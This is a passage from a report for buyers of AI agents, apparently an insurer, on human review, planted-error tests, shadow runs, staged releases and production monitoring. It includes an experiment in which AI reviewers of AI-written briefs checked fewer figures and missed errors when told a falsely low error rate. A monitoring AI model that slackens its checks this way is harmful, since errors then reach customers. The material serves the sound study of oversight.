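Some of the best evidence supports asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. In the skin study, both laypeople and doctors deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that such "cognitive forcing" measures reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed to reduce bias in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing measures may have made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also cites an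 earlier finding that users tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

Reviewers who decide first also have to do the whole job, so they lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. The insurer could require this for large refusals and use ordinary approval for routine replies.

The effect of explanations on reviewers' accuracy seems to depend on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong,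 radiologists with the ranked list still gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, but its first choice was right on only 65% when it gave a ranked list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The figures for wrong advice also come from only a handful of cases.

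In five earlier studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. This is a more useful rule for buyers. The claims agent could follow it by showing the exact policy clause beside each statement about cover, so that a handler can compare them in seconds. Listing sources seems to help in a similar way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study linking listed sources in a model's answers to lower over-reliance.

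The EDPS checklist also recommends displaying a confidence score. In the clinical-audit tests, models differed a lot in how well their confidence signalled errors, so the insurer should check this on its own claims before showing handlers a score.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect, though it may have been too small to matter. Showing workers three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them more careful afterwards. When workers had to correct any figure they rejected, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy did not suffer, but an insurer mainly worried about missed errors should let a handler reject a reply with one click and leave the rewriting to someone else.

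People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. This is weak evidence for choosing staff, because it is only a correlation and covers only the minority of workers who had answered an attitude survey.

The effect of training is harder to judge. Twenty hours of it did not protect the Pakistani doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without it. EDPS's TechDispatch cites research in which direct exposure to system failures during training reduced automation bias. The agent's failures in the acceptance test would make good training material, as long as the insurer doesn't reuse them to test the same handlers.

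### Rare errors and planted ones

Participants in these experiments met errors often. In the Pakistani trial, half of the diagnoses offered to the group with flawed advice were wrong. Four of the seven scored figures in Beck and colleagues' task and 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were also wrong. Handlers at an insurer whose agent fails on 0.5% of cases would meet errors far less often. According to EDPS, it is well documented that people become less vigilant when failures are rare, so in normal work these handlers may well catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

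Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. EDPS presents this as a way to keep people alert, and its checklist recommends similar planted errors for staff who supervise automated decisions.

The insurer's stronger reason to plant errors is to measure how well its reviewers catch them. An override rate can't show this. For example, police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS, but that could be because the system was good or because the officers were passive. If the insurer plants 100 faulty replies in a month and handlers catch 80, their detection rate for that kind of fault is probably between 71% and 87%.

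Handlers would score misleadingly well if the planted faults were swapped digits, so misapplied exclusions are a better test of what they miss. The software must also keep any planted reply that a handler approves from reaching a customer.

### What reviewing 30% of cases costs

Suppose handlers review 30% of the agent's 100,000 monthly cases, close to the share required for one of the better systems in the clinical-audit test. At three minutes each, these 30,000 reviews take 1,500 hours a month, the work of about 11 full-time staff. A manager under pressure could cut each review to one minute and save 1,000 hours a month.

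Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of what that saving would cost. It comes from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error is present and a reviewer looks steadily, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Suppose κ is two minutes for claims, the agent makes 500 mistakes a month, and 400 of them are among the reviewed cases.

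| Minutes per case | Hours a month | Share of errors found | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 39% | 157 | 343 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 63% | 253 | 247 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 78% | 311 | 189 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 95% | 380 | 120 |

Cutting review time from three minutes to one would save 1,000 hours a month but let another 154 mistakes through. The longer review therefore takes about six and a half hours of work per extra mistake caught, which is worth paying for if a mistake costs more than that to correct. Going from three minutes to six takes about 22 hours per extra mistake caught. The 100 mistakes in unreviewed cases get through however long the insurer spends on each review.

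Under the model, a longer look eventually reveals the error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. More time will not help a handler who doesn't know the exclusion. Having to work fast is different from choosing to, and Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on the AI's suggestion when their time was limited.

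The cut wouldn't show up in the insurer's ordinary figures either. They would show faster reviews and perhaps fewer disputes between handlers and the agent. The EDPS's checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during review. If managers raise the quota, they should track the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in the same weeks.

Lijo's model also predicts that reviewers who trust the agent too much will work faster and miss more. The paper tested this with AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs, so the result is only suggestive about people. When the reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true level, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Quoting the vendor's best benchmark score to handlers could have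 a similar effect.

### Do oversight rules give false comfort?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 such policies. It argues that they take for granted that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they cannot. In an op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warns policymakers and companies against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to harm. If a rule requires only that a reviewer be present, a buyer can deploy a faulty system and point to the reviewer when something goes wrong.

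One reply is that Green's evidence counts against careless review, not against giving trained staff the cases most likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiment, people received 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so its confidence was a good guide to where people might be needed. But seeing the AI's two likeliest answers gave people little help with the questions it had got wrong. Their accuracy on those rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 17.4 points on the questions it had got right.

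Calculations in favour of selective review tend to assume a success rate for the human reviewers, which is the point in dispute. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on American food benefits. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that staff correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If staff correct only 60% of flagged errors, 17 jurisdictions reach their target for payment errors, the same number as when the AI's detection rate drops to 60% instead. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the number to 24 or 25. Chatrath and colleagues likewise assumed a 90% success rate for reviewers in their clinical-audit method.

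The experiments with real people bear on the dispute more directly, and their results are mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues' result supports Green, because experienced professionals who knew that a model discriminated still did not correct for it. The doctors' results in the skin study support the reply. The Pakistani trial counts against any version of the reply that relies on a training course alone. On this evidence, Green is right about rules that require only that a human be involved, but too pessimistic about experts who check a narrow question they could have answered themselves.

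EDPS is close to Green's position on one point. According to its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until it is fixed. An agent that needs people to check 30% of its claims may well be such a system.

ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, proposed a practical test for the EU's rules, which is to try out the human oversight and not rely on it if it does not prevent harm. The insurer can do this in a week or two. It could take 300 past claims with agreed answers, including 60 that the agent got wrong, and randomly assign handlers to decide them with or without seeing the agent's reply. If handlers who see the reply make more mistakes on those 60 claims than those who don't, the insurer should have handlers decide such claims before they see the reply, or stop the agent from deciding them.

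## Trials in live use: shadow runs, staged release and randomised comparison

The insurer has to try the agent on live cases to see what happens when a customer misreads the agent's reply, argues with it or acts on it, because past claims cannot show this.

| Design | What the insurer does | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Records the agent's replies to live messages without sending them | Wrong replies, missing data, a changed mix of cases | How customers and handlers respond |
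| Staged release | Gives a new version to 1% of customers, then more, and returns to the old one if a measure crosses a limit | Crashes, delays, large faults | Small rises in the failure rate, rare severe failures |
| Randomised comparison | Lets chance decide which customers, handlers or offices get the new version | Whether the version caused a change | Rare failures, and anything nobody measured |

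### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, software copies each customer's message to the agent, which looks up the claim and drafts a reply. A handler who cannot see the draft deals with the customer as usual. Staff later compare a sample of drafts with the handlers' decisions, and a third person settles the differences, since the handler may have been wrong.

An agent needs an extra precaution because it also takes actions. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a silent phase in which an agent cannot alter clinical records. The insurer could give its agent a dummy payment tool that logs each request without moving money. Long conversations are harder to shadow because the customer's second message responds to the handler's reply, not the agent's, so only the agent's first reply gets a fair test.

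*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow run that exposed a fault that a test on archived images could not have revealed. The model predicts which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90 on past images. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney. The main cause was the image format, because the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had also suspected the new patients' younger age, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second shadow run.

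Smaller declines in performance seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models for predicting laboratory results generally scored several points lower in silent use than on past data, possibly because some archived hospital data were not available at the moment of prediction. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of live cases got worse, compared with 20.3% in the test set. This lower rate would raise the share of alerts that are false.

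Systems built on LLMs show the same pattern. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of LLM agents that search doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. For current side effects, the system's F1 score was about 0.92 on past notes but 0.72 in a three-month silent run.

In published accounts, silent trials lead to repairs more often than to cancellation, though hospitals that abandon a model probably have less reason to write about it. *From compute to care* describes a hospital early warning system that needed many updates after silent testing and a phased launch exposed problems with the model and its data feeds.

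How long a shadow run should last depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers hospital models that predict when patients will get worse, and found that silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. In two weeks, the insurer would collect about 46,000 drafts, but perhaps none related to a storm.

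### When good predictions change nothing

A shadow run can test a model's predictions, but not whether acting on them improves outcomes. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University Hospital of Zurich of a model that predicts which patients will miss MRI appointments. In a 13-month shadow run, the model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. The hospital went ahead and, for nine months, randomly assigned high-risk patients to receive a reminder call or no call. Of those assigned a call, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of those assigned no call.

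The silent test could not have predicted this because it involved no calls, and 42% of the patients did not answer the phone. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who did not (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who pick up the phone may be more reliable anyway. With 274 patients in one group and 460 in the other, the trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

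The model also performed worse in the trial than on past data. On past data, 31% of the 20 patients it ranked riskiest each week missed their appointments. In the trial, which included about 19 high-risk patients a week, 22% of those who got no call missed theirs. A shadow run can detect that kind of decline, but finding out whether the calls worked required a trial.

### Staged release and stop rules

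Before a staged release, the insurer writes down what it will measure, which results will stop the release and who can stop it. It then gives the new version to 1% of customers, chosen at random, and keeps each customer on one version so that nobody gets conflicting answers. If the results stay within the limits, it expands the release to 10%, then half, then everyone. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* adds that an operator should suspend a system when the data it requires are unavailable, even if its measured performance still looks good.

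A small first stage finds small faults very slowly. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700. At 1% of traffic, the new version handles 1,000 cases a month, so the insurer would wait nearly eight months. At 10% it would wait about 23 days, and with traffic split evenly, less than five. Someone also has to mark about 15,400 replies, which at five minutes each takes nearly 1,300 hours.

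With a fault this small, the new version causes about 39 extra failures over 7,700 cases, whether it handles them in eight months or five days, so a slower release does not spare customers. A small first stage is valuable because it limits the harm from a large fault. Suppose the insurer stops the release if it finds 20 or more failures in the first 1,000 cases. This rule stops the release 98% of the time if the true failure rate is 3%, but only about 12% of the time if the rate is 1.5%. It would stop a good version, with a 1% failure rate, less than once in 100 releases. As with the acceptance test, the insurer should decide in advance when it will check for a difference, because daily checks would raise the risk of a false alarm.

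Rare, severe failures may not show up even in the larger trial. If the new version pays the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, there is a 46% chance that no such payment occurs in 7,700 cases. Detecting a rise in that rate from one to two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 cases per version, or nearly five months with traffic split evenly. The payment cap and daily limits therefore have to cover this risk.

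A shadow run needs fewer messages to detect a rise in wrong replies, because both versions answer every message. Suppose the new version gets 0.6% of messages wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 0.1% of messages that the old one got wrong. The failure rate again rises from 1% to 1.5%, but about 2,200 messages are enough to detect the change. The insurer could therefore do this comparison first, then use the staged release to look for delays, customer complaints and faults in later turns of a conversation.

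Returning to the old version stops new harm but cannot recall letters already sent or payments already made. It works only if the old model is still available and someone has practised the switch. The insurer should test the switch before the first customer gets the new version, including on claims that are partly processed.

### Penda Health's clinics

A randomised comparison assigns the system at random, so other differences between the groups with and without it tend to balance out. The insurer could randomise customers if the agent replies to them directly. If the agent advises handlers, it is better to randomise handlers than individual claims, because a handler who has seen its advice on one claim may apply it to the next. If handlers share tips, it may be better to randomise whole offices. But claims decided by the same person tend to have similar results, so randomising handlers or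 offices requires more claims than randomising individual claims.

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, used this design. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the clinician may open, and red means there is a warning the clinician must acknowledge. An earlier version worked only when clinicians asked for help, which they did in about 60% of visits.

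*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda Health randomly gave an AI decision-support tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

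The second study was a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. It ran from April to July 2025, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (published June 2026).

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 106 clinicians, 39,849 visits | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients |
| Efforts to increase use | Coaching, peer champions and individual feedback | No added incentives or enforcement |
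| Quality of care, as judged from records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better odds of an appropriate diagnosis (1.74 times) and treatment plan (1.71 times) |
| Patient outcomes, with and without the tool | Not feeling better: 3.8% and 4.3% (not significant) | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% and 2.0% (not significant) |

The error reductions in the first study come from its main period, which followed a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. During that month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who could see the alerts left a red warning unresolved almost as often as those who could not. Penda then began coaching clinicians, showed them how they compared with colleagues and asked them to write their notes during the visit. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning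 fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout with much of the improvement. It probably helped, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap, and Penda had also fixed a technical fault during the first month. Staff watching clinicians at work found that alerts were arriving too late because the system was handling many requests at once, a problem that had not appeared in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

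The gains in quality are credible but modest. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), though that should not favour either group. A greater concern is that the raters judged written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

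The later trial had more independent funding, from the Gates Foundation, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Slightly more patients in the tool's group had a treatment failure, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, their odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

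Some benefit may have been lost because clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice fully. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial found no harm caused by the tool, but detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

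Patients' reactions could have misled both teams. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine. Similarly, an insurer that judged its agent by customer satisfaction could reward it for promising cover that the policy does not provide. Some faulty updates have passed live comparisons because they were judged by measures like satisfaction.

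Buyers will rarely find such trials for the product they are considering. HealthDay (2026) reported that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

### Speed and accuracy at work

A trial that measures only speed can make careless work look efficient. Gallifant's team measured both speed and accuracy in a randomised experiment with 17 clinical research staff, who reviewed notes with and without help from AI agents. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. The odds of getting every label right rose by 45%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 108%. Accuracy in grading the severity of side effects did not clearly change.

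Agreement between reviewers rose much more, from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that increase may have come from reviewers accepting the same suggestions, including wrong ones. An insurer running a similar trial should therefore check handlers' decisions against independent answers rather than treat agreement as accuracy. An experiment with 20 notes provides little evidence about rare errors or about how staff would work after months with the system.

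### Offline gains and live results

Technology companies can compare many versions of a system on live users, and they have long found that better offline scores may not produce better live results. *Learning to Match* (2018), from the travel site Booking.com, explains one reason. If a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and makes no new mistakes, it and the old model still agree on 90% of cases, so most users see no difference. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) reports that Airbnb's first neural network to rank live search results left bookings unchanged. The engineers valued the test mainly because it proved that the new system could handle live traffic.

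Offline tests can also fail to predict how language models perform in live use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 live experiments on a programming assistant. One benchmark's measure of unwanted suggestions seemed to track how often programmers dismissed suggestions. But the benchmarks did not give a validated ranking of live performance, and one association between benchmark and live results reversed between two phases of the work.

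Users also change what they write in response to the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows mathematically that a comparison on a fixed set of prompts cannot by itself predict a live result when this happens. If the insurer's new agent gives shorter answers, customers may send more follow-up questions, which the old test cases do not contain.

Offline gains do sometimes carry over to live use. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) reports that offline gains in relevance went in the same direction as live gains in clicks and purchases, though the link was weaker for models trained on users' past engagement. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) calls good scores from an LLM judge necessary but not sufficient. Its five-week live test on tens of millions of members found a benefit, but only a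 0.2% increase in viewing of unfamiliar titles.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding from offline results whether to release a change, drop it or test it live. Such a rule depends on a record of how offline gains translated into live gains for similar changes. The Copilot team had 20 such comparisons, which were not enough, and an insurer that updates its agent four times a year would need five years to collect that many.

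Most of these companies were trying to increase clicks, purchases or use, which depend on users' tastes. The accuracy of a reply about the policy depends less on taste, so the insurer's offline error rate should carry over better to live use, provided the test cases match live ones. However, *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* describes a hospital that validated a commercial product before introducing it and still got too many false positives in practice.

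### Consent, harm and permission to run a trial

In a live trial, the customers who get the new version bear most of the risk, while later customers and the insurer get much of the benefit. The first of the two Penda studies relied on the clinics' general consent form, and an ethics committee agreed that patients did not need to give separate consent. The later trial asked patients or their guardians for written consent and had an independent safety board, which reviewed results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

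Shadow runs usually face lighter review because they don't change how customers are treated. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hospital managers were able to approve the work as a service evaluation because the AI system's output was hidden from the British radiologists. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that shadow studies in the United States typically get a faster ethics review, but that the reviewers must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

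Hiding a tool's output from its users can raise an ethical problem. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The tool had generated several red alerts that might have prevented the death, but the clinician could not see them. An infant in the group whose clinicians had the tool also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have noticed. A shadow run therefore needs a rule for handling urgent outputs. The insurer could have someone outside the trial read the most serious ones the same day, even though acting on them would slightly weaken the comparison.

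An insurer may have no ethics committee to set such rules. It could tell customers that a trial is under way, let them choose a human handler, and exclude urgent claims from the trial, such as those from people who have lost their homes. If the new version turns out to have refused valid claims, the insurer should reopen every affected claim, including those where the customer did not complain.

A buyer can run a trial before purchase only if the vendor allows it. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* says that hospitals should get trial access, but notes that a vendor may instead ask for the hospital's data and return the results. That arrangement lets the buyer check accuracy, but not delays, the effect on staff, or whether the vendor's employees edited the output. Penda and its software supplier offer outsiders a demonstration copy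 of AI Consult for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month, subject to an agreement.

A general contractual right to test may not cover a live trial. The insurer also needs permission to process real customers' messages before it commits to buying, access to the logs, and a promise to keep the old version available for a fixed period after each update. If the new version gets only 1% of traffic, the insurer would need at least eight months to detect a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%, so the old version would have to stay available at least that long for the insurer to switch back.

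## Studies of monitoring in deployed systems

After a full release, the insurer no longer has an old version running beside the new one for comparison. It has to find failures in live traffic while the model provider, the vendor and its own policy writers keep changing things. The broadest account of how organisations do this is *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Monash and Deakin universities in Australia. Its 94 sources include 37 academic papers, 39 product websites and 16 papers posted online before formal publication. Some of the same researchers also ran the survey of 91 practitioners described earlier.

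### From setting a limit to making a repair

The review divides monitoring into six stages. A model update could make an agent misread dates, so that it wrongly tells some customers they have missed the deadline for a claim.

| Stage | What the insurer does | Who usually does this kind of work, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Decides to track the share of claims refused as late, normally 2%, and to investigate if it passes 3% | Mostly people, with some help from software in setting baselines and limits |
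| Observe | Records each message, the dates the agent read in it, and the decision | Software, once people have set it up |
| Detect | Calculates the share every day and compares it with the limit | Software |
| Notify | Alerts the claims manager on duty | Software sends alerts, but people have to look at dashboards |
| Analyse | Reads the refused claims and finds that the agent swaps day and month | Mostly people |
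| Respond | Sends late claims to handlers, returns to the old model and reopens the refused claims | Software for filters and some retraining, people for the rest |

A weak stage can waste the work of all the others. If nobody had thought to track late refusals, no one would look at the evidence in the logs. The 3% limit would not help customers if the alert went to a shared inbox that staff rarely open.

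Products concentrate on the stages that software already handles well. Eighteen of the 94 sources offer ways to measure drift, though only nine describe drift as a difficulty. The most commonly reported problem, mentioned in 31 sources, is the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause, and Naveed and colleagues found little direct help for it. Thirty sources mention unclear responsibilities or missing skills.

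The automatic responses in these sources are mainly retraining the model and blocking content with filters. The insurer cannot retrain its vendor's model. A buyer that can retrain its model should still find the cause of the fault first, because retraining on a corrupted feed of policy dates, for example, would build the error into the model. The insurer needs a written list of what to do for each alert, such as pausing one type of refusal, and who may do it at a weekend.

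### Six ways to detect a failure

A fixed threshold raises an alert when a number crosses a limit. Suppose the agent normally hands over 5% of cases to staff, or about 167 of the 3,333 it receives each day. If this number varied only by chance, a limit of 205 would set off a false alert about once in two years. But handovers also rise on Mondays and after storms, which will cause more false alerts unless the limit is adjusted for these patterns.

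Comparing distributions can reveal a change in the whole mix of cases. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The insurer sorts claims into categories and compares each category's share in a reference period, e, with its actual share now, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

| Type of claim | Reference month | Month after a storm | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
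| Theft | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Roof damage | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Other | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |

The total PSI is 0.29. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this storm would raise an alert.

The rule of thumb ignores the number of cases. With 11 categories and only 100 recent cases, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.1 on average. Significance tests, by contrast, are too sensitive when there are many cases. With 100,000 cases in each month, a rise in roof claims from 10% to 10.4% would be statistically significant, although its PSI would be about 0.0002 and no handler would notice it. Naveed and colleagues list this oversensitivity among the problems that existing tools have not solved.

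Error rates on labelled samples measure failures directly. The insurer's handlers already decide 1,000 random cases a month without seeing the agent's reply. If they find 15 failures in three months, the true rate is probably between 0.28% and 0.82%. This range is much narrower than a single month with five failures would give, but it takes three months to obtain.

Subgroup checks are meant to find failures that the overall rate hides. Suppose 5% of customers write in imperfect English, and the agent fails on 3% of their cases and 0.9% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is about 1%. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include about 50 from this group, and there is a 22% chance that none of the 50 would be a failure. The insurer therefore has to deliberately sample more of these customers' cases. It also has to expect false alarms if it checks many groups. With 20 independent groups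 and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%.

An LLM judge can read many more conversations than handlers can, perhaps 5,000 a month, and compare each statement about cover with the customer's policy. If the judge's model changes, its marks may shift even though the agent has stayed the same. The insurer can detect this by having the judge mark the same few hundred replies every month, using replies whose correct marks are known.

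A trace is a record of each step an agent took. Suppose an insurer's agent requests a $400 payment, the request times out, and the agent sends it again. The reply correctly tells the customer that $400 is on its way, but the insurer has paid twice. A check on the reply would find nothing wrong, but a rule that searches the trace for two payment requests on one claim would raise an alert.

### The evidence behind the tools

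Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. They found no formal evaluation in 45 of those 78. Another 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use.

The figure of 45 partly reflects where the reviewers looked. Most of those sources are product websites, and a company may have test results it does not publish there. The review also left out methods tested only on benchmarks or simulations, with no sign of practical use, which lowers the share with an evaluation. The count shows that a buyer who reads a vendor's website will rarely find out how many failures the tool detects, but it does not show that most monitoring tools fail.

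The websites instead offer evidence of popularity. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored over 10 billion model outputs. A monitor could be used that widely and still miss most failures. Sentry's claim that its users resolve incidents 20–30% faster is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it concerns incidents that somebody had already noticed.

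The nine live evaluations cover monitors such as AlerTiger, which checks the health of LinkedIn's models, Data Sentinel, which checks data, and Anthropic's weapons filter. The review records what kind of measure each evaluation used, but not how many faults the monitor caught or missed. The live figure Anthropic published for its weapons filter was a refusal rate, not a detection rate. Across the whole review, evaluations usually measure accuracy, speed and data quality, and few measure effects on staff or business results.

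The insurer can get better evidence by testing the monitor itself. Naveed and colleagues recommend fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault and record whether the monitor detects it, how long detection takes, and whether the monitor identifies the right component. In a test copy of the claims agent, the insurer could load last year's policy wording, disable the search for policy documents, and make the payment tool respond twice. A vendor that sells monitoring should be willing to spend an afternoon on these tests.

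Such a test should cover the whole system, because most monitors cover only part of it. The review distinguishes five layers: preparation of the data, the model's predictions or replies, the agent's steps, the computers that run the system, and the business process that uses the results. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. This count slightly understates the coverage of monitors for predictive models, which have no agent steps to watch. The gaps still matter for the claims agent, because a missing policy document can lead to a wrong reply that goes unnoticed until someone complains.

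Monitors also tend to measure what is easy to obtain. Many sources track changes in inputs or outputs, but only two track concept drift, in which the correct answers change for the same inputs. Input monitors missed this kind of change in the card-fraud experiment.

### Scattered logs and withheld information

Rao and colleagues examined monitoring from the point of view of people who have to run it. NIST's three workshops, held in April and May 2025, drew on staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and the team also read 87 papers. It sorted the results into six categories:

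- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available
- human factors: how people use the system and what they make of it
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether the system follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people's lives

Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, and security came up less often. A buyer's monitoring plan that covers only accuracy, uptime and attacks would therefore miss much of what practitioners worry about, such as whether customers understand the system's replies.

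Scattered logs are probably the most practical problem for a buyer. When the claims agent pays the wrong person, the insurer's system holds the customer's message, the vendor's holds the agent's steps, the model provider's holds the LLM call, and the bank's holds the payment. If each system numbers its records differently, someone has to match them by time and amount, which is hard at 3,333 cases a day. The Monash review recommends a shared identifier that follows each request through every component. Adding one costs little if the insurer asks for it before the vendor connects the systems.

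Information about incidents may also exist without reaching the buyer. Workshop participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Sometimes a vendor cannot share it because activity logs contain personal data or because it has promised confidentiality to business customers. If the same agent invented policy terms at another insurer last week, the confidentiality clause in that insurer's contract may prevent the vendor from telling this one. A buyer could ask for a notice that does not identify the customer but states what the agent did wrong, in which version, and how the vendor corrected it.

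Some gaps in monitoring arise inside the buyer's own organisation. Staff may put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts, which monitoring of the purchased agent doesn't cover. Feedback forms are a poor substitute for monitoring because, as one participant noted, most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Participants also struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and make sure they could monitor each new feature before it went live.

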